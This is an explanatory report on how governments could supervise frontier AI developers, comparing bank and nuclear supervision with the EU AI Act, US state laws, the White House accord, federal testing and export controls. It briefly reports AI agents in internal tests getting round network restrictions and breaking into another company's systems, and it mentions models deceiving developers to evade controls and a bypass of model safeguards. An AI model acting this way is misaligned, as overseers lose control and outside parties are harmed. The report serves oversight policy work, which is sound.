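# Supervising increasingly capable AI: who should oversee it, what they must see, and how oversight should grow with the systems

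## What does it mean to supervise an AI developer?

Supervision is a form of regulation in which officials may look inside a company and use their own judgment about what to require of it. Governments supervise banks and nuclear power stations because the companies that run them know their own business far better than any ministry does, and their failures can hurt people who never dealt with them. Some lawyers and policy researchers want governments to supervise the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) too.

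*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as rights to information combined with discretion to act on it. The information rights let officials see non-public material without first opening an investigation. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at any level and ask for more information. Discretion lets them choose how to respond to what they find, from giving informal advice to delaying a product launch. Without the power to give orders, officials could make little use of what they learned, and the company would have little reason to respond to them.

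### What an AI developer makes

A model is a program that a developer trains by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify the models that need attention. An amount of compute at which a duty or a stricter level of oversight begins is called a threshold.

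A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They say "could" because many precautions have to come before anyone knows what a new model can do. Developers find out through evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. Many models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, often comes before any public release. Some developers also publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

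An AI system's capability, reach and responsibility can grow separately. A hospital's billing office might use a model to draft letters. The model's capability, or what it can do at its best, grows if the developer trains a better version. Its reach, or where it acts and what it can access or change there, grows if the hospital connects the old version to patient records and the pharmacy. Its responsibility, or the decisions it makes without a person's approval, grows if staff stop approving each change it makes. Only the first kind of growth involves training, so officials who examined only new models would miss the other two.

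Pranav Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, combines similar quantities in a formula for the damage a model could do if it went wrong:

score = C × A × R

C is training compute, a stand-in for capability. A is autonomy, from 0 for a system that takes no actions to 1 for the most independent system yet seen in the industry. R is reach, from 0 for a completely isolated model to 1 for the most widely deployed one. Suppose a model has a reach of 0.02 because it runs on nearly isolated machines. If the developer connects it to customers' systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its score rises 25-fold without any new training. A completely isolated model would score zero however capable it was. Mehta considers that misleading because reach can expand quickly. Mehta would therefore rescore a model whenever its reach changed and set a minimum R for the most capable models.

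The formula helps keep the quantities separate but is less useful as a measurement. A score of 1 always stands for the industry's current leader, so an unchanged model's score falls when a competitor builds a more independent one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before. Compute is also only a rough guide to capability, since Anderljung and colleagues note that better data and new algorithms can also bring a model to the frontier.

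### Supervision in banks and reactors

Banking offers the best-documented example of supervision. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the work of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that oversees most of the country's largest financial groups. Its supervisors check whether firms obey the rules and look for unsafe practices that no rule mentions.

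Supervisors may ask for any report or data that a firm produces. They receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly documents on the performance of each business line, its risks and the firm's internal controls. They meet managers regularly and often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to trouble. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Occasionally a team examines one subject in depth, tests individual transactions and writes a formal report. In 2014, examinations of single firms took the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, compared with 113 for routine monitoring and other tasks.

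Standing teams supervise the largest US banks. Michael Bennett, in a LessWrong essay that argues for applying this model to AI, puts the teams at 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest US bank groups in 2014. According to the New York Fed's records of hours worked, its teams for the largest firms ranged from eight to 21 people, with an average of twelve, plus about nine specialists in particular risks at each firm. Staff normally move to supervising another firm within five years, partly to keep them from adopting the firm's point of view.

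When a team finds a fault, it can respond in several ways. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed sent the largest firms it supervised about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", confidential letters that name a problem and set a time for fixing it. It sent about 160 more that demanded immediate action, reached some 20 confidential agreements and took about 20 formal actions, such as public orders to stop a practice. A firm that breaches a formal action can face fines or limits on its growth. Supervisors can start with a severe measure if the fault is serious. The bank stays responsible for managing its own risks, and the supervisor judges how well it does so.

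This range of responses separates a supervisor from an observer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome the promise but find three things missing: funding that the company cannot cut off, known steps for escalating a concern, and the power to stop something. They do not think a government has to supply all this from the start. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed, and statute later took over this role.

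Nuclear supervision relies more on having inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at each operating power plant, while the plant's operator remains responsible for safety and must correct every breach. Bennett thinks people overstate the importance of working on site. A reactor is a physical process, whereas bank supervisors can get most of what they need on a screen, and the New York Fed had begun moving its teams back to its own offices, partly to protect their independence. Bennett cares more that supervision is continuous, with information arriving year-round, and dedicated, with specific people assigned to one company long enough to understand it.

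Both regulators are loosening their supervision. *NRC adopts ROP updates* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC approved changes that would cut annual hours of direct inspection by 38 per cent. In April, the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) told examiners to issue formal criticisms of a bank's soundness only where a flaw has significantly harmed its finances or creates "a significant probability" of such harm. Examiners should normally accept the bank's internal audit as proof that a flaw has been fixed. They should no longer test whether the fix lasts, which Eisenbach and colleagues had described as a key question. Reviews that compare several large banks now need a senior official's approval. The stated purpose is to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of paperwork.

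The Fed also plans to cut its supervision staff. Its supervision division in Washington would shrink from around 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). The Fed official Michael Barr objected that this would slow the Fed's response to risks. Because bank supervision is changing, anyone who recommends it as a model for AI has to specify which version they mean.

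### One release under five kinds of regulation

Suppose a developer plans to release a new agent in three weeks. Its staff discover that the model can break into a type of controller that water utilities use. The safeguards stop most requests for help with such attacks but miss some. The engineers disagree about how much the model adds to what a skilled attacker could already do.

Under fixed rules, the outcome depends on what the legislature wrote beforehand. A law that requires developers to test for attacks on infrastructure and hold back any model that fails would stop the release, but a law that covers only biological weapons would allow it. A single phrase can change what a developer must do. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If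 We're Lucky* gives uncertainty about the scope of that duty as one possible reason why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public software package repository. Fixed rules also have advantages, since companies can read them in advance and they treat every company alike.

Licensing makes the developer wait for approval, much as a drug company must show test results before it sells a medicine. Here the developer would have to show that it had dealt with the controller problem. But by the time a model gets a licence for release, the developer's own staff may have been using it for some time. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also discuss licences for development, and compare them with the special certificate that US law requires for experimental aircraft. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they warn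 that premature government action could lock in the wrong requirements.

Liability law would allow the release, and the courts would become involved only if something went wrong, such as an attacker shutting down a waterworks. The prospect of paying damages might persuade the developer to wait. But Wills doubts that traditional liability can deal well with harms to society as a whole, such as the use of a model to develop weapons. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes using protection from liability as an incentive. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

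An outside auditor, such as one of Ball's certifiers, might well find the same weakness as the engineers. The developer would then decide what to do about it, unless a contract or law attached a consequence to the finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues also object that an audit comes after the training run.

A supervisor would have a good chance of already knowing about the controller problem from test reports or a meeting with the engineers. She could question the engineers separately and ask for a repeat of the test with weaker safeguards. She could then allow the release, require changes, or delay it while the utilities repaired their equipment. Wills wants supervisors to be able to time releases so that critical institutions can adapt. If the developer later gave the agent wider access or let it act without approval, she could reconsider her decision. The drawback is that the developer cannot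 predict what she will decide, and another official might decide differently.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Because of that uncertainty and the power it leaves with officials, Wills would use supervision only where necessary. The longer paper behind the post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), sets three conditions: supervision could achieve the aim, no other approach can, and the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three.

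The claim that no other approach will do is most convincing if it means that no other approach is enough on its own. Wills's own scheme includes elements of the alternatives. A law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they submitted to supervision, and supervisors could revoke licences in extreme cases. Supervisors would use their discretion in cases that the law's drafters failed to foresee.

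Bennett gives three reasons to expect many such cases in AI. First, companies learn to meet predictable reporting requirements while ignoring their purpose, and an official who can ask for anything is harder to game. Bennett is unsure whether AI companies are especially prone to this, but notes how much money is at stake. Second, the companies are complex, and even the people who build their technology understand it poorly. Third, safety can deteriorate between scheduled checks, particularly during internal deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a case from 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Inspectors whose visit was timed for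 a product launch could have missed the whole incident.

Another reason not to copy bank supervision too closely is that it can be slow. At the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed, the "matters requiring attention" closed by November 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve, which is a long time in AI development.

Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, would begin with only whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency mandates. Bullock argues that these would inform governments without significantly hindering innovation or restricting what companies build. Wills also wants to hold off on rigid rules at first, but they still differ on whether to give officials the power to delay or change a release before there is a clear need for it. A good argument for granting the power early is that a legislature is unlikely to pass a law in the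 three weeks before the imagined launch. But a government that waited could learn a good deal about how to use the power from a few years of reports.

Whether the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion depends on which harms supervision is meant to prevent. Bennett assumes that AI risks are at least as large as those in finance and nuclear power. Wills accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and sees this as a reason for a system in which supervisors can monitor now and tighten requirements later. But officials may act arbitrarily, delay useful products or come to serve the companies they oversee (capture), and the secrets they hold would attract hackers. All these dangers grow with the supervisor's remit. The aim seems to outweigh them when supervision is limited to a short list of catastrophic harms, but much less clearly when it extends to a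 general power over AI products.

Supervision also has to be feasible. Dedicated teams are expensive, and Bennett thinks they are affordable only when there are few companies to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and had eight bank groups under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier, which could pay for their supervisors through fees, as is standard in finance. That number may rise as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, in which case Bennett would want lighter tiers of oversight for some developers. Open-weight models are harder to supervise because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, once the weights are public there is no company for a supervisor to work inside.

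Bennett admits that no measure of an AI model's safety is comparable to the risk measures used for banks and nuclear reactors. Banks calculate value at risk, an estimate of how much they could lose over a set period, and nuclear engineers calculate core damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident that damages a reactor's core. Bennett argues that the lack of such a measure for AI strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. That is a sound argument against fixed rules, because a rule needs an agreed number more than a judgement does. But it does not show that supervision would work, since a supervisor still has to justify an order to the company and perhaps to a court. Federal Reserve examiners must now have evidence for their estimates of how likely and how serious a harm is before they formally criticise a bank's soundness. One accepted proof is a loss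 that would leave the bank short of capital. A supervisor who wanted to delay the imagined agent would have one worrying test result as evidence, and engineers would disagree about what it meant.

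## What supervision is already in place?

An official would need a legal right to question the engineers before the imagined launch. Since August 2026, European officials have had an enforceable right to information and the power to test a model and take it off the market. California requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government has no such statute, but in June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide.

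### The European Union

National authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission alone oversees general-purpose models, through its AI Office. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. Their providers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

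Every provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a training-compute threshold, must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the models carry systemic risk.

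The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the AI Office its safety framework, which states the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. By the time each model goes on the market, the developer also submits a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

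Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one, or that withholds information or access, can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

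The AI Office therefore has both parts of what Wills calls supervision, the information and the discretion. But the Act does not provide for a standing team at each developer or a right to sit in on meetings, as bank supervisors have, so officials have to know what to ask for. In the three-week launch, the AI Office might also receive the model report only on the day the agent went on sale, and could then restrict the agent only after customers had it. The Commission could not fine these providers before August 2026, so there has been little time to see how firmly it will act.

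In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that mainly concerned other parts of the Act. The Commission wanted to give companies that use AI in high-risk settings, such as hiring, more time to comply. It also proposed putting the AI Office in charge of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so that the office, which already oversees a system's capability, would also oversee more of its reach.

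### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes any role outside evaluators played. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

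The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. It also receives summaries, normally every three months, of each large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public does not see these summaries. They give officials some warning about models that a company may never sell, but officials have to take them largely on trust because SB 53 gives the office no right to enter a company, question its staff or test a model.

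*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind the law. A government may entrench bad rules if it acts early and leave people exposed if it waits, so California lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that can inform later policy. Officials are then supposed to verify what the companies claim, but this part of the arrangement is much less developed than the rest. The paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

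SB 53 makes formerly voluntary promises legally binding. A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But the developer writes the framework itself and may weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

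Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalties are modest, at up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company in the top tier. For the smallest of those companies, the EU's fine of 3 per cent would be about fifteen times as large.

New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI* reports that the act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already examines banks and insurers,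 so the new office will have colleagues experienced in supervising companies, but the office's main task under the act is to make developers more transparent.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and likewise requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Unlike the California and New York laws, it will also require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers release several models a year, so a yearly audit still leaves long gaps.

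### How quickly must a developer report an incident?

New York will give developers 72 hours. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case they must alert the police or another suitable authority. The AI Act sets no number of days and requires a report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice supplies the numbers for companies that signed it:

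- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

These deadlines matter less than the events that trigger them. California counts its 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York's governor described the 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that one has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI's July audit counted as that determination, a report would have been due about two months after the first sign of trouble, even under New York's deadline. The code is stricter because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start its deadline.

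It is also unclear whether the break-in would have counted. California's definition covers deaths and injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An intrusion that hurts nobody qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The incident fits the Code of Practice better because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but a developer could still argue that the duty does not cover a model in internal testing. A supervisor with routine access would not depend on how the company classified the event.

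### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump now wants federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. This includes watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company will also keep its models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. An independent committee of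 the company's board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the fixes happen.

Banks have similar layers, but a government supervisor can also read the resulting reports and act on them. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that making the measures law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

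The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

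Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the audit is any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and that the companies will set their own minimum standards a month after hiring the auditors who will judge them. The accord provides no penalty for missing a date.

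### Federal testing before release

Federal testing began with voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the newer agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions help testers see what a model can do if someone defeats its safeguards.

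Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not create a comparable test for biological weapons or for models that escape their developers' control.

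The order describes all this as voluntary, and section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Ten days later, the government nevertheless imposed a licence requirement on one developer through other means.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and gain access to hacking abilities.

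On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI restricted the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) calls this government vetting unprecedented. Commerce ended the Anthropic controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). OpenAI received approval for a full release in July.

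#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let officials tell a single company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using that risk to control access by every foreigner in the world.

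It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the person receives the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress has also been considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

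The government's best reply, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that access gradually becomes a transfer of the technology through distillation, since a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It concludes that the order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain". The government's case looks considerably stronger for employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

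One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Officials could then issue a similar order, and developers would be no surer of their rights than before.

#### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government's steps together amounted to a licence, though no single one did. It reasons that after the order against Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. OpenAI's conduct supports this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one.

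That describes the events of June and July 2026 well, but it is weaker as a description of a lasting system. It rests on two companies over about four weeks, and nobody has shown that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic for failing to cooperate. The think tank also overstates the conflict with the executive order when it calls the letter a stark contradiction of it. Section 3(c) of the order limits only what that section authorises, and another clause leaves the agencies' existing powers alone. The administration could therefore promise a voluntary scheme and still use export controls. The promise offers developers little reassurance because it protects them from only one route to a mandatory licence.

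Just Security, an online law and policy forum, points out that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, so pressure from Commerce may not be the only reason they take part. A developer might value a government-approved list of early customers, or want officials on its side if something goes wrong.

The process is also unusually secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers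 could share them with foreign governments. The export controls also had little internal scrutiny. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of the bureau that runs them told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the move and that the law did not require them to.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might teach attackers something. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules about who decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that no criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, and that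 the standards agency publish criteria for partners. Neither change would reveal the test questions. Congress could also write the process into law, which the FRONTIER Act, one such bill, attempts to do.

### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests leading models before and after release, but only because developers agree to it. The institute cannot demand access, fine a company or delay a launch. If it found that a model could break into a waterworks, it could only tell the developer and the rest of the government. Other British regulators do have such powers in their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for example, can investigate how a company handles personal data, including a leak of medical records by an AI model, and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide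 turnover.

China regulates generative AI services when they are offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads this work. Officials can inspect providers, make them explain their training data and algorithms, and order a service suspended if the provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank that opposes licensing, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens may use and what those products may say. Political censorship is a large part of the system, so its strong powers do not mean it is good at finding catastrophic risks. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the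 public in China, which leaves out most internal deployment.

### What officials can do under each regime

Only the EU and China have standing legal powers to inspect AI developers and stop a general-purpose model or public AI service. In the US, states obtain information but cannot hold back a release. The federal government has held back releases, although it has no general right to information. The table shows the position on 6 December 2026.

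| Regime | Status | What developers must publish or report | Can an official inspect or test? | Can an official halt a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Training-data summary; notice of systemic-risk models; serious incidents | Yes, through demands for documents and access to the model | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |
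| California SB 53 | In force | Safety framework; model reports; incidents; summaries of internal risk | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Safety framework; incidents | No general power to test models | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect January 2027 | Safety framework; incidents | Independent auditors check developers yearly from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Timetable for technical controls | No; companies hire their own auditors | No |
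| CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Nothing compulsory | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
| US export controls | In force; use against AI models legally uncertain | Licence application, if Commerce demands one | No general power to test models | In effect, as with Anthropic in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Nothing specific to frontier models | Yes, if the developer agrees | No |
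| China's Interim Measures | In force for public services | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Yes | Yes, by suspending the service |

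## Which developers, models and uses should be covered?

Before officials can question a developer, a law has to cover it. Lawmakers can define a law's scope by use, model or company. Much of the EU's AI Act concerns uses such as hiring, but its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models depend mainly on each model's training compute. California's rules depend on the model's training compute and then on the company's revenue.

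### Use, model or company

Rules about use apply where people could get hurt. Two hospitals might run the same model, one to draft letters and the other to order drugs, and only a rule about use would treat them differently. Such rules also leave developers free to experiment. But some dangers start before a model is used. If it learned to deceive people during training, a hospital would have little chance of noticing and no way to correct it.

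Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, and add that use-based rules can apply very widely. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the ad.

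Rules about models put the work on a few developers instead of thousands of customers. Developers know most about a model and can change it before anyone else uses it. But danger does not always lie in a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass inspection alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Rules about models would also not cover a developer that let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or that failed to screen new staff who might sabotage its safety systems.

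Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. They compare AI with finance, where a failure anywhere in a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. It makes sense to regulate medicines one by one because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through its maker's later actions. Regulating the company also avoids arguments over when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer would regularly report any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or runs, and would report big decisions in between, whatever it called them.

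Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that rules covering only the largest developers could leave too much out. If dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, the rules would not reach those companies, and they say they have no very good answer to that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on what to supervise than on how to choose which companies to supervise. A law can use a company's models to decide whether to cover the company, and then cover everything risky that the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, and California partly does it. Its law covers a developer that has even one model above a compute threshold, and the largest developers must also report on risks from internal use.

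### Why the laws count compute

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26, ten times as high. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10^26 for its reporting requirements.

A developer can work out both numbers before anyone has tested the model. Lawmakers needed such a measure because testing is one of the duties, so a developer has to know whether it is covered before it tests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions, the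 first due by January 2027. Reviewers must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Compute does well on all of these. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that compute tracks capability and risk, and recommends it as a first filter, but not as the only basis for deciding what precautions a model needs. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that without a threshold, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which would hurt start-ups most.

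California's $500 million revenue test, which includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, also spares smaller companies. The bill originally set the figure at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation.

Losing that power matters because compute thresholds become outdated quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends that every threshold come with a way to update it. The Commission can change the EU's figure through secondary legislation, but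 California's reviewers can only recommend that the legislature change the state's.

### A worked example

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. A common estimate of pretraining compute is:

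training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

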